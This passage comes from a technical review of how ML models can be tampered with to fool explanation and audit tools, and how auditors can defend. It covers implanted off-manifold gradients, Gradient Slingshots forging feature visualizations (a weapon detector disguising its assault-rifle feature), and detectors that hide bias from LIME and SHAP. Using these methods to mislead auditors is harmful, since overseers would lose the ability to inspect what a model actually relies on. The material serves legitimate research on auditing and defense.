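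In simple models, weights along directions perpendicular to all the data keep their initial values during training. This doesn't carry over directly to language models, where there may be no such directions. BERT has around 30,000 tokens but only 768 numbers in each token's embedding, so the embeddings can easily span every direction. Training may therefore change all the weights that read the embeddings, even though the loss doesn't determine the gradient at each token.

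Wang and colleagues experimented on text classifiers from 2020, nearly all based on BERT. The argument about isolated points also applies to large models that generate text, because they read tokens through embeddings as well. However, Sarpong and Commey say that what a faithful attribution should look like for these models is largely an open problem, partly because the same prompt can lead to different outputs and partly because the right unit of explanation could be a token, a passage or a whole document.

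### Feature visualizations that end at a chosen image

Researchers use feature visualization to find out what a part of an image model responds to. A feature is a single unit or a direction in a layer's activations. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the feature's activation fastest. Researchers treat the final image as a picture of what the feature detects. Most images along the way look nothing like photographs, so ordinary training barely constrains the gradients that guide the search.

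Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, exploit this to make the search end at an image of their choice. Let q be the numbers that describe the current image (its pixels or, more often, the strengths of its spatial frequencies), and let q* describe the chosen image. They fine-tune the model so that the feature's activation along the way approximates

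F(q) = C − (γ/2) · ‖q* − q‖²

This is an upside-down bowl with its highest point at q*. Its gradient, γ(q* − q), points straight at q* from everywhere. With a step size of ε, each step of the search becomes

q ← (1 − εγ) · q + εγ · q*

and the distance to q* shrinks by the factor 1 − εγ. If εγ = 0.1, about half a percent of the distance remains after 50 steps.

Giving F this shape everywhere would destroy the feature. The construction therefore changes F only in a "tunnel", which consists of all straight lines from a small ball around the expected starting point to another small ball around q*. Since each step leads directly toward q*, a search that starts in the first ball never leaves the tunnel, and it converges if ε < 1/γ. The manipulator has to know roughly where the search starts, but this is predictable because standard software starts from noise with a mean of zero.

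The fine-tuning loss has two terms, like the one for saliency maps, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

α · (preservation term) + (1 − α) · (manipulation term)

The manipulation term is the average of ‖∇F(q) − γ(q* − q)‖² over random points in the tunnel. The preservation term is the mean squared change in activations on real images, for both the feature and the rest of its layer. For vision transformers, Bareeva and colleagues used a manipulation term that compares F with the bowl directly, which avoids second derivatives and takes only minutes.

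They illustrate the method with points in a plane. One class fills a disk of radius 2 around the origin, the other a ring between radii 4 and 5, and a small network separates them perfectly. The search starts near (15, −20) and the target is (20, −10), both more than 20 units from the origin. After fine-tuning on 50,000 points from the tunnel, the network's output for the first class rises along a curved ramp to the target, while its values on the data stay largely the same. The fit can only be approximate because, with the chosen γ of 0.025, the bowl rises by about 1.6 between the two points, but the output is a probability and can't rise by more than 1.

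The convergence proof covers plain gradient steps that start inside the ball. In practice, the software often also rotates, shifts and rescales the image at every step to get clearer pictures. The starting point may also lie outside the ball. In the MNIST experiment, the ball has a radius of 0.1, but a starting vector of 784 random values with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically has a length of 0.28. The evidence that the attack works on real networks is therefore experimental.

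On MNIST, the visualization of the output for "zero" turned into a cross. Its structural similarity to the chosen picture rose from 0.04 to 0.75, and accuracy fell from 99.7 to 99.0 percent. The results were less exact on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where the researchers tried to replace the visualization of "wolf spider" with a photograph of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. The new visualizations contain the dog's eyes, spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the composition of the photograph. Their similarity to the photograph, measured with the image model CLIP, rose from 0.53 to 0.69, and accuracy fell from 76.1 to 75.1 percent. Lowering α from 0.64 to 0.5, which gives the manipulation more weight, raised the similarity to 0.72 but reduced accuracy to 71.5 percent. With α = 0.1, both were much worse.

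Larger networks could be manipulated with less loss of accuracy. In 16 networks of different sizes trained on CIFAR-10, replacing a cat with a goldfish in a feature visualization lowered accuracy by 51 percentage points in the smallest network and by 2 to 5 points in the four widest.

Having a path from the start of the search to the target image seems to matter. Another fine-tuning attack, ProxPulse, raises the activation around the target image without creating such a path. In the comparison by Bareeva and colleagues, ProxPulse left the similarity to the Dalmatian at 0.53 or 0.54 and reduced accuracy by at least 7 points.

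Their most practical example is a weapon detector built on CLIP. They trained it to classify assault rifles as harmless, then manipulated the direction in CLIP's activations that corresponds to assault rifles. The feature's visualization now shows a penguin, and its similarity to the chosen photograph rose from 0.60 to 0.88. The feature still separates assault rifles perfectly from other images, and the detector still classifies all of them as harmless. It recognizes 98.0 percent of other weapons, compared with 99.3 percent before. An auditor who labels features by their visualizations would see a penguin feature contributing to the "harmless" decision and miss that the feature responds to assault rifles.

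Bareeva and colleagues propose a defense: looking at the real images that activate a feature most. The preservation term keeps activations on real images nearly the same, so these images should still show what the feature detects. Of the 100 test images that activated the rifle feature most, about 91 were the same before and after the attack, and none showed a gentoo penguin, the species in the photograph. For the wolf spider feature, about 72 were the same.

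However, a Dalmatian now ranked first for the wolf spider feature, a side effect of choosing a realistic target. The tunnel runs from noise to a photograph, where the altered activation is meant to be highest, so the change can spread to similar real images. A manipulator could avoid this with an unrealistic target, but in the researchers' tests such targets usually gave worse forgeries. The defense also doesn't stop every attack. Bareeva and colleagues cite work by Geraldin Nanfack and others in which fine-tuning changed the list of most activating real images.

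### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

Explanation methods that only query a model don't use gradients, but most of their queries are off the manifold too. LIME makes many copies of an input, adds noise to their features, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP replaces random subsets of the features with typical values from the data and works out each feature's contribution from the results. When the data describes people, both methods can produce combinations of values that no real person has.

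Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, use a classifier to detect such queries. Given a biased model g and a harmless model c, they define

g̃(x) = g(x) if x looks real, and c(x) otherwise

They train the detector, a random forest, to tell the original training data from copies altered in the same way as in LIME or SHAP. In their tests, g used only race or gender, and c used one or two features unrelated to that attribute. The table shows the results when c used one feature.

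| Dataset | LIME: sensitive feature no longer ranked first | SHAP: sensitive feature no longer ranked first | Same decisions as g, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime (US communities with high or low violent crime) | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The LIME version made the same decisions as g on all held-out data. The SHAP version changed the decision for a quarter of the communities, so it is a much weaker example of altered explanations with unchanged predictions. One likely reason is that SHAP's copies keep some real values and are harder to tell from real data.

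The attack on LIME became very effective once the detector's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, exceeded 0.8. Changing how LIME weights the copies by distance made no difference, presumably because the weights don't affect where the copies are. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defense against this attack.

### Where the altered behavior lies

An explanation method is misled only if it evaluates the model where the model was altered, and the three constructions alter it in different places.

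| Construction | Location of the change | Misleads | Less affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facade | Slope right at the data | Gradient, SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
| Gradient Slingshots | A path from noise to the chosen image | Feature visualization | Real images with the highest activation |
| Detector with a harmless model | At the distance of the altered copies | LIME, SHAP | Gradient at real inputs |

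Wang and colleagues expect the facade not to affect LIME and SHAP, because these methods compare outputs and don't use gradients. Conversely, gradients can reveal the bias in Slack and colleagues' model, which equals g wherever the detector classifies the input as real. If this includes a small neighborhood of a data point, the model has the same gradient as g there, which reveals the bias if g has a useful gradient. The simple rules in their experiments don't have one.

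Moving the queries closer to the data isn't a complete solution. An auditor could add less noise in LIME until the detector mistakes the copies for real data. But with very little noise, the coefficients of the linear model approach the gradient, which a facade can falsify. In principle, one model could contain all three changes, because they can occupy different regions of the input space. Wang and colleagues leave open whether anyone can train one model to fool every method.

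Sarpong and Commey recommend restricting the queries to the data manifold, for example by using a generative model to fill in the missing features. This would prevent a detector from recognizing the queries, but the auditor then needs a second model and has to verify that it describes the data correctly.

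## Projecting explanations onto the tangent space

A manipulator who keeps every prediction on the data can rewrite only the normal part of the gradient, so an auditor can discard that part and look at the rest. Anders and colleagues propose this as a defense. They define the projected explanation of a model g at a data point x as

ĥ(x) = P∇g(x)

where P projects onto the tangent space at x. For the two-pixel models 3x₁ + x₂ and 4x₂, which agree on all the data but have different gradients, the projected explanation is (2, 2) in both cases.

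### Why matching models have the same projected gradient

Let g and g̃ be two smooth models with the same output at every point of the manifold, and let x be one of those points.

1. Choose any tangent direction v at x. Some curve c(t) stays on the manifold, passes through x at t = 0 and has the velocity v there.
2. The curve never leaves the manifold, so g(c(t)) = g̃(c(t)) for every t.
3. Differentiating both sides at t = 0 gives ∇g(x) · v = ∇g̃(x) · v.
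4. The difference ∇g(x) − ∇g̃(x) is therefore perpendicular to every tangent direction, which means that P∇g(x) = P∇g̃(x).

The result holds for an implanted gradient of any length. But step 3 requires the outputs to agree at every point on the curve, so agreement on a finite test set isn't enough.

For input × gradient, Anders and colleagues project the gradient first and then multiply by the pixel values. The proof still holds because the result depends on the model only through P∇g. For Integrated Gradients, each gradient along the path would ideally be projected onto the tangent space at its own point, but most points between a black image and a photograph are off the manifold and have no tangent space. Anders and colleagues instead use the final image's P for the whole path, which they found more robust in practice. The proof doesn't cover this shortcut, since the gradients of g and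 g̃ can differ in every direction at points off the manifold.

*Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) shows how a similar shortcut fails on the output side of a network. The paper studies networks that predict a direction, so the length of the output vector doesn't matter. In its example, one input affects only that length. Projecting once, at the end of the Integrated Gradients path, gives this input a score of about −2.56, while integrating the derivative of the predicted angle along the whole path gives it zero.

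### Two estimates of the tangent space

For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues estimate P from nearby images:

1. Find the nearest neighbors of the image in the training set. They used 200 for FashionMNIST.
2. Fit a 30-dimensional plane as close as possible to the image and its neighbors.
3. Choose 30 perpendicular unit vectors q₁, …, q₃₀ that span the plane's directions, and set P = Σᵢ qᵢqᵢᵀ.

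This requires neighbors that are slight variations of the image. On CIFAR-10 the neighbors differed too much, so the researchers trained an autoencoder for each class instead. They computed the decoder's Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every number in the code. A singular value decomposition of J gives perpendicular directions in image space, ordered by how strongly the code changes the image along them, and the leading ones define P. The procedure took about 48 hours on four Tesla P100 graphics cards.

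For an ideal autoencoder, the columns of J span exactly the tangent space. Suppose the encoder and decoder are smooth, the decoder rebuilds every data point perfectly, and its outputs always lie on the manifold. If we move a data point along a tangent direction v, its code changes and the decoder's output must also move by v. Every tangent direction is therefore a combination of J's columns. Every column is also tangent, because changing the code never takes the output off the manifold.

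Real autoencoders meet these conditions only approximately, and Anders and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof for approximate cases. They used VQ-VAEs, which round the code to entries from a learned list, and trained each for only three epochs.

The dimension of the estimated space also matters. The researchers chose 30 by checking how well the plane's directions reconstructed the images, but estimates of k for MNIST range from 7 to about 150. If the true k is near 100 and the 30 directions all lie in the tangent space, g and g̃ still get identical maps, but the maps omit part of the gradient that affects predictions. If the true k is 10, the gradient can still be manipulated in at least 20 of the 30 dimensions.

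Curvature adds another error. On a circle of radius 1, the line from a point to a neighbor at distance 0.2 makes an angle of 5.7 degrees with the tangent. If the tangent were estimated from that neighbor alone, a tenth of any implanted gradient would remain after projection. Neighbors on both sides would largely cancel the error, but in many dimensions the nearest images may not surround the point evenly.

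### Attacks on the projected map

The projected maps of the original classifiers looked much like those of the classifiers manipulated to show a "42", but Anders and colleagues report the numerical comparisons only in charts without printed values.

A manipulator who knows about the projection could include the projected map in the fine-tuning loss. Anders and colleagues tried this with the same drawing and the same weight, γ = 4, and again on FashionMNIST with γ = 9. In both cases, the projected maps were considerably harder to manipulate than the unprojected ones.

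This is weaker evidence than it appears, because very little of a "42" lies in the estimated tangent space. On FashionMNIST, a drawing unrelated to the data has only about 4 percent of its squared length in the 30-dimensional plane, so even a manipulator with full control of the tangent part could reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the drawing. Taking absolute values for display loosens this limit somewhat. The experiment doesn't show whether the attack failed because the outputs fix the tangent part or because the target was unreachable. A better test would use a target inside the plane, such as the projected map of another class.

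Anders and colleagues also tested whether the projected maps highlight pixels that matter to the classifier. They removed the highest-ranked pixels, filled the gaps using the surrounding pixels, and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell. They report that the projected versions of the gradient and of input × gradient did well on FashionMNIST.

Such a check is useful because an explanation can be unaffected by irrelevant changes and still be poor. Bin Zaqy and Bent found this for networks that predict the orientation of objects. When they explained the full prediction, removing the pixels they identified turned the predicted pose by 14.1 degrees more, on average, than removing those identified by the usual method. A simpler score that was also unaffected by irrelevant changes produced almost none of this improvement.

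### The loan model after projection

In the loan model, where taxes are always 0.4 × income, the weights for gender, income and taxes are (0.9, 0.1, 0) before the manipulation and (0.9, 400.1, −1000) after it. To project the original weights, we remove their component along the normal vector n = (0, 0.4, −1). Since w · n = 0.04 and n · n = 1.16,

Pw = (0.9, 0.1, 0) − (0.04/1.16) · (0, 0.4, −1) ≈ (0.9, 0.086, 0.034)

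The manipulated weights differ from the original weights only by a multiple of n, so projecting them gives the same result. Gender now makes up 88 percent of the explanation for both models, so the manipulation has failed.

But taxes receive credit although the original model ignores them, and the amount depends on the units. With the scaling above, input × gradient gives taxes 14 percent of the two financial features' combined contribution. If the bank records taxes in a unit ten times smaller, so that taxes = 4 × income, their share rises to 94 percent. The predictions and the original model's calculation are the same in both cases. The share changes because which directions are perpendicular depends on how we measure distance, and there is no natural way to measure it across features as different as gender and money.

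The calculation treats gender as a tangent direction, as Anders and colleagues do when they describe the data by the single equation for taxes, but the applicants lie on two separate lines, one for each gender. This affects an auditor who estimates the tangent space from nearest neighbors. Applicants of different genders are at least 2 apart, while applicants of the same gender are at most about 1.08 apart. With a moderate number of neighbors, all of a woman's neighbors are therefore women, and the fitted line has no gender component. The projected explanation is then (0, 0.086, 0.034) for both models, which hides the discrimination even in the honest model.

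### A one-degree error in the normal

The projection also has to be more accurate when the implanted gradient is larger. In the loan model, the implant 1000 · (0, 0.4, −1) has a length of 1,077. If the estimated normal is off by an angle φ, a residue of length 1,077 · sin φ remains after the projection. An error of one degree leaves a residue of about 19, compared with a true gender signal of 0.9.

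The direction of the error determines what an auditor would see:

- If the normal is tilted within the income–taxes plane, the residue falls on the two financial features. Gender's share of the explanation drops to about 3.5 percent.
- If the normal is tilted toward gender, the displayed gender weight becomes about 20 or −18, depending on the sign of the tilt. The negative value would suggest that the bank favors women.

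To keep the residue below a tenth of the gender signal, the error has to be under 0.005 degrees.

In this example, the auditor could achieve such accuracy by fitting a plane to the applicants' records. A one-degree tilt within the income–taxes plane would miss the highest earner's taxes by about 0.02, which is easy to detect if the records are exact. If taxes varied that much, the manipulated model's scores would be off by about 20, which would expose the bank's manipulation. The danger is greater when P comes from distant neighbors on a curved manifold or from an imperfect autoencoder, because the estimate can then be wrong even if the data are exact. For images, the implant can also be weaker. If it is about as long as the original gradient, a one-degree error leaves less than 2 percent of the implant after projection.

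### Should an explanation follow the model or the data?

Whether giving credit to taxes is a mistake is a long-standing dispute about Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. To compute them, one reveals the features of an input one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. The dispute concerns what to assume about the features not yet revealed. Write S for the set of revealed features:

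- The interventional version fills in the rest with values from random people, whatever the revealed features are: v(S) = E[g(x_S, X_rest)].
- The conditional version uses only values that fit the revealed ones: v(S) = E[g(X) | X_S = x_S].

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the interventional value for a linear model as wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's mean. The table compares this value with the other explanations for the loan model, showing the credit per unit of income above the mean and assuming that income doesn't depend on gender. For the projected gradient, we multiply each component by the feature's distance from its mean.

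| Explanation | Original model: income | Original model: taxes | Manipulated model: income | Manipulated model: taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley value | 0.1 | 0 | 400.1 | −400 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Projected gradient | 0.086 | 0.014 | 0.086 | 0.014 |

The conditional version splits the credit equally because either feature reveals the other, and changing the units doesn't affect the split.

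Defenders of the interventional version argue that a feature the model never uses should get no credit. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model, built with health records from 25,535 people, that predicts death within five years without using body mass index. Body mass index still ranked as important under the conditional version because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. Defenders of the conditional version reply that the interventional one evaluates the model on people who could not exist, such as someone with a high income and no taxes.

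Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and for a rejected loan applicant they recommend being true to the model. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more. For a linear model this is almost true by definition, because a feature's interventional Shapley value, wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), is exactly how much the score falls when that feature is set to its mean. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature while the rest stay fixed.

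For scientific discovery, "True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommends conditional values, which are true to the data. Its test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so the conditional ranking found more of the 40 than the interventional one. Interventional values gave a similar gain when the model spread its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

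In their 2026 review, Sarpong and Commey still present the matter as a disagreement. They cite one group that recommends interventional values for almost all uses and another that prefers conditional values in risk management.

Manipulation strengthens the case for explaining how the model behaves on the data. The interventional values of 400.1 and −400 describe the manipulated function correctly, but an auditor can't use them to learn how the bank treats real applicants. There is still a case for explaining the function itself. If a clerk enters a tax figure that is 0.001 too high, the manipulated model's score falls by 1, enough to turn a man's approval into a rejection. The projected and conditional explanations don't reveal this sensitivity, because they are identical for the original and manipulated models.

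### Shapley values that use only real data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for the conditional version in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* and test it on a manipulated model. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it for 200 epochs with a penalty on any change in output when a person's recorded sex is switched. The new model was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5 percent of the data. The interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both models.

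A model can reproduce the same bias by using other features that reveal a person's sex, and the conditional values reflect this. But they would also assign importance to sex if the model used one of those features for a legitimate reason, so they can't be used as evidence that anyone tried to hide something.

Frye and colleagues also show that, as a model becomes perfectly accurate, its conditional values depend only on how well each feature predicts the answer. To check this, they used ten survey questions about drug use to predict whether people had taken LSD, and trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of questions. The gains in accuracy from adding a question agreed with the conditional values of a single fixed model. So the conditional values of an accurate model mostly describe the data, as their critics say.

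Interventional values can be wrong even for a model that has not been manipulated. In an artificial test, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden bit, and the first five were flipped in outliers. The detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation should rank those five features highest. Interventional values failed in a quarter of the cases with minimal noise and in two thirds with the most noise. Conditional values failed far less often.

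The difficulty is computing the conditional expectation. Frye and colleagues offer two methods. One trains a generative model to fill in missing features. The other trains a second network g′ to predict the model's output from the revealed features alone, by minimizing the average of

(g(x) − g′(x_S))²

The table gives this error on test data. The error can't reach zero because the revealed features don't determine the output. For the drug survey, the lowest possible error is 0.0436.

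| Dataset | Interventional filling | Generative model | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (predicting age from size and weight) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The second network is useful for audits because its training evaluates g only at real data points, so a manipulated model never receives an artificial query it could detect. Two models with the same outputs on the training data provide the same training targets. The auditor has to train a new g′ for every model, but doesn't need an estimate of P.

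Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise between interventional and conditional values. They fill in missing features independently of the revealed ones, as the interventional version does, but keep only the combinations that a classifier labels realistic. They report that the resulting values are robust to changes in the model off the manifold and depend less on correlations than conditional values do. The values lose this second advantage when the features determine each other exactly. In the loan model, the only realistic tax figure for a given income is 0.4 times that income, so income and taxes again share the credit equally.

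They also show a flaw in an earlier proposal, which multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input so that unrealistic inputs count for little. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal features and the model is exp(x₁²/2), the density's factor exp(−x₁²/2) cancels the model's output, and the product depends only on x₂. The method therefore gives no credit to x₁, the only feature the model uses.

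### Paths that follow the manifold

Integrated Gradients evaluates the model along a straight line that mostly runs off the manifold. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, replace the line with a curve of realistic images. They train a variational autoencoder, whose decoder turns short codes into images, and look for the path between two codes that minimizes

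½ · ∫₀¹ ‖J(z(t)) · z′(t)‖² dt

Here z(t) is the code at time t, and J · z′ is the rate at which the decoded image changes. The minimizing path is the shortest one on the decoder's surface, called a geodesic. The attribution of pixel i is the integral along this path of ∂g/∂xᵢ times the pixel's rate of change.

Zaher and colleagues report clearer maps and much greater resistance to targeted attacks, but these attacks alter the image and leave the network unchanged. Keeping the path on the manifold isn't enough to protect the heatmap if the network itself is altered. If c′ is the direction of the path and u is a gradient implanted normal to the manifold, then u · c′ = 0, so u doesn't change the sum of the attributions. But the heatmap displays the individual products uᵢc′ᵢ, which needn't be zero.

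The loan model is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere, and every path gives feature i an attribution of wᵢ times the feature's total change. Along a path of realistic applicants whose income rises by 0.5, the attributions are 0.05 for income and 0 for taxes in the original model, but 200.05 and −200 in the manipulated one. Removing the implant also requires projecting the gradient at each point of the path.

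*Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a variant that chooses the baseline so that the attribution lies in the tangent space. A manipulated model could still produce a different vector in the tangent space, so this doesn't provide the same guarantee either.

Other methods take the geometry from the classifier. Salek and Enguehard's Geodesic Integrated Gradients, from *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), follows shortest paths under a distance defined by the model's derivatives. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, start at the input and move it step by step toward a point where the model assigns every class the same probability. Neither method needs a generative model, but whoever controls the classifier also influences the path.

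FRInGe would hide gender in the manipulated loan model even more than the plain gradient does. If we ignore its smoothing terms, which are intended for images, each step follows the weight vector. Each feature then changes in proportion to its weight, so its attribution is proportional to the square of that weight. Gender's share would be less than one in a million, compared with 0.06 percent for the plain gradient. FRInGe's tests on six ImageNet architectures address the quality of its maps, not their security against manipulation.

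### Counterfactuals made with a decoder

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that gets a different prediction, such as the same face with a smile. Searching directly in pixel space usually ends in an adversarial example. Dombrowski and others instead search among the codes of a generative model, in a method they call diffeomorphic counterfactuals. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, give the update as

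z ← z − η · ∇_z C(g(dec(z)), y′)

where dec is the decoder, y′ is the desired class, C is the classification loss and η is the step size.

Off-manifold changes to the classifier do not affect this search if every decoded image lies on the manifold. The search uses the classifier only through g(dec(z)), which then equals g̃(dec(z)) for every z. Two models that agree on the data manifold therefore lead to the same counterfactual from the same starting point. The chain rule gives the same result, because a small step in the code moves the image by −η · JJᵀ∇C, where ∇C is the gradient with respect to the image, and Jᵀ removes the part of ∇C normal to the manifold.

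A diffeomorphism is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so if the generator is one, its code needs as many numbers as the image has pixels. Projecting with such a generator shrinks the gradient's normal components but doesn't remove them. If changing the code moves the image a hundred times less in a normal direction than in a tangent one, JJᵀ weakens the normal part of the gradient by a factor of 10,000 relative to the tangent part. A sufficiently strong implant could still be visible in the projected explanation.

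In their 2026 paper, Zaher and colleagues criticize the method for treating the space of codes as flat. They say its steps often lead to unrealistic images, on which a manipulator could have changed the model's behavior. They also point out that adversarial examples exist on the manifold, so a realistic counterfactual may not be meaningful. Their own method searches for a whole path of images and measures distances using networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. It aims to explain standard classifiers and addresses poor counterfactuals rather than manipulated models.

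### Large images and diffusion models

In 2020, Anders and colleagues described estimating the tangent space for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging. Diffusion models have since made it easy to generate realistic images of that size. Stanczuk and colleagues showed, when estimating k, that these models can also supply directions nearly normal to the manifold. But building P for a full ImageNet image would require around 150,000 such directions, which would take up about 91 gigabytes per image at four bytes per number.

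Another method avoids the matrix and takes less computation. It uses a diffusion model's denoiser, which estimates the clean image behind a noisy one. With very little noise, an ideal denoiser approximates the map to the nearest point on the manifold, and the derivative of that map at a data point is P. An auditor could therefore obtain P∇g by multiplying the gradient by the denoiser's derivative, which takes roughly one backward pass through the denoiser.

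The accuracy of this shortcut is less certain than its cost. Suppose the data vary by s in some direction and the noise has size σ. For normally distributed data, the ideal denoiser keeps the fraction

s² / (s² + σ²)

of a gradient in that direction. With s = 10σ it keeps 99 percent, as it should for a tangent direction. With s = σ/10 it still keeps 1 percent, and 1 percent of an implant a thousand times as long as the true gradient is ten times the true gradient. Less noise would help in theory, but a trained denoiser's errors also matter more when there is little noise to remove.

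Salek and Enguehard mention a 2024 method that uses a diffusion model to keep an Integrated Gradients path near the training images, and the 2025 study of model inversion discussed earlier estimates tangent spaces from Stable Diffusion's decoder. No published experiment appears to have used a diffusion model to project a manipulated classifier's gradients, so the accuracy of such a projection against a deliberate implant in large images is unknown.

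## How an implanted gradient can be detected

The gradient behind a misleading saliency map still correctly describes how the output responds to a small enough change in the input. A model with an implanted gradient therefore reacts to changes that never occur in real data, and an auditor can test for the gradient by making such changes on purpose.

### Sensitivity and cancellation in the loan model

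The bank's manipulated weights for gender, income and taxes are (0.9, 400.1, −1000). With these weights, a small error in the tax entry can reverse a decision. If a woman with an income of 0.5 enters taxes of 0.199 instead of 0.2, her score rises from −0.85 to 0.15 and the bank approves the loan. An auditor could discover this from approvals and rejections alone.

The input × gradient scores look odd too. For a man with the same income, they are 0.9, 200.05 and −200. They add up to 0.95, but their absolute values add up to 400.95, about 420 times as much. In the original model, both sums are 0.95.

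This cancellation follows from the geometry. The implant u is perpendicular to the data, which lie on a plane through the origin, so every applicant x satisfies

Σᵢ uᵢxᵢ = u · x = 0

The terms uᵢxᵢ are the implant's contributions to the input × gradient scores. They cancel for every applicant, however large the implant is.

A smaller implant would weaken both signs but make gender more visible in the gradient. If the bank adds λ · (0, 0.4, −1), gender's share of the gradient is 0.9/(1 + 1.4λ), and a tax error of 0.001 shifts the score by 0.001λ. Reducing gender's share to 1 percent requires a λ of about 64, and the same tax error shifts the score by only 0.064.

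The nonlinear version of the loan model, in which the score has zero slope with respect to gender at both gender values, shows neither of these signs, so the auditor has to take a larger step. Switching the gender entry from −1 to 1 raises the score by 1.8.

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos prove a general version of this check in *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020). If two inputs differ in only one feature and receive different decisions, an explanation that never credits that feature must be false. Real data may not contain such pairs. An auditor can create them artificially, but a manipulator can prepare for that, as Frye and colleagues did when they trained their census model to ignore a change in a person's recorded sex.

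### Why deep networks may not show these signs

The implant in the loan model stands out because the original weights are almost entirely tangent to the data. Their normal part has a length of 0.04, compared with 1,077 for the implant. In a deep network, the normal part may be large even without an implant. Anders and colleagues argue that many explanation methods respond mainly to normal directions, but they don't measure this. In Bordt and colleagues' digit classifier, the normal part made up about 90 percent of the gradient's squared length.

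A manipulator could replace that normal part with a picture of the same length. The whole gradient would then have the same length as before, so the network would be no more sensitive overall. If the picture were unrelated to the data, the new gradient would have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with it. A test that measures only how strongly the network responds to small steps would not detect the change.

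Cancellation between positive and negative input × gradient scores isn't reliable evidence of an implanted gradient in image models either. If an image has 784 pixels of similar absolute value and the gradient is random, the absolute scores add up to about 0.8 · √784 ≈ 22 times the typical size of the signed sum. A network with a mostly random gradient would therefore show strong cancellation even if no gradient had been implanted.

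Testing particular directions is more informative than measuring overall sensitivity. If every map shows the same "42", the auditor can add a faint "42" to the images. If the score then changes as the gradient predicts, the network does respond to that pattern. But the manipulator can confine the response to a thin layer around the data, so the auditor has to try very faint copies as well.

### Tampering and accuracy are separate questions

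An auditor may want to know whether someone tampered with the explanation, or whether it describes what the model uses on real data. The checks below often give evidence about only one of these questions.

A tampered model and an untampered one can compute the same function, so the function alone can't prove tampering. Training a linear model on flat data leaves the part of its weights normal to the data unchanged. If that part started at about 1000 · (0, 0.4, −1), training without tampering could produce the bank's manipulated weights. Such a start is so unlikely that the weights are still strong evidence of tampering, but an implant of ordinary size would be much weaker evidence.

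Schneider and colleagues prove a similar limit for decisions. If someone reverses every decision of a two-class model and supplies matching explanations, the result looks the same as a model trained normally on reversed labels. To detect the reversal, an auditor needs outside knowledge of what the labels mean.

The second question concerns only the model's behavior on real data. A network that no one has manipulated can still give a poor explanation, because much of its gradient is left over from its initial weights. Conversely, a developer could deliberately remove the part of a linear model's weights that is perpendicular to the data. This would change the explanation without changing any prediction on the data, and the new explanation would describe the model's behavior there more accurately.

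### Comparing maps and models

An auditor who has the network and an estimate of the tangent space can compare each raw gradient with its projection onto that space. A large difference doesn't prove tampering, though. Anders and colleagues found that projected maps were generally much less noisy than raw ones, and they attribute the noise to normal components that training leaves undetermined.

The shape of the gradient's component normal to the data manifold is better evidence of manipulation than its size, because leftover initial weights are unlikely to produce the same recognizable drawing for every image. But Anders and colleagues note that their fine-tuning loss can also use different targets for different groups of images. If a manipulator chose plausible heatmaps as targets, the normal component would contain no obvious drawing.

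Another option is to train several reference models and check whether the suspect explanations fall outside the usual range. Schneider and colleagues developed such a method for auditors who receive only a model's decisions and explanations:

1. Train reference models to imitate the decisions, using random subsets of at least a third of the available inputs.
2. Compute each reference model's explanations and average them.
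3. Measure how far each reference model's explanations are from the average, as a mean squared difference.
4. Do the same for the suspect explanations, and investigate further if their distance is unusual.

They tested detection on text classifiers with Grad-CAM explanations. The false explanations either left out certain words or multiplied each word's score by a random factor. Given enough knowledge of the domain, a separate classifier trained on labeled examples of honest and deceptive explanations detected even seemingly minor deception with more than 80 percent accuracy. Detection with reference models doesn't need such labels, but *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) reports that the experiments used 35 reference models.

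These experiments altered finished explanations, not the models. An auditor with access to the model could expose the deception by recomputing the explanation, but an implanted gradient would pass this check because it is the model's actual gradient.

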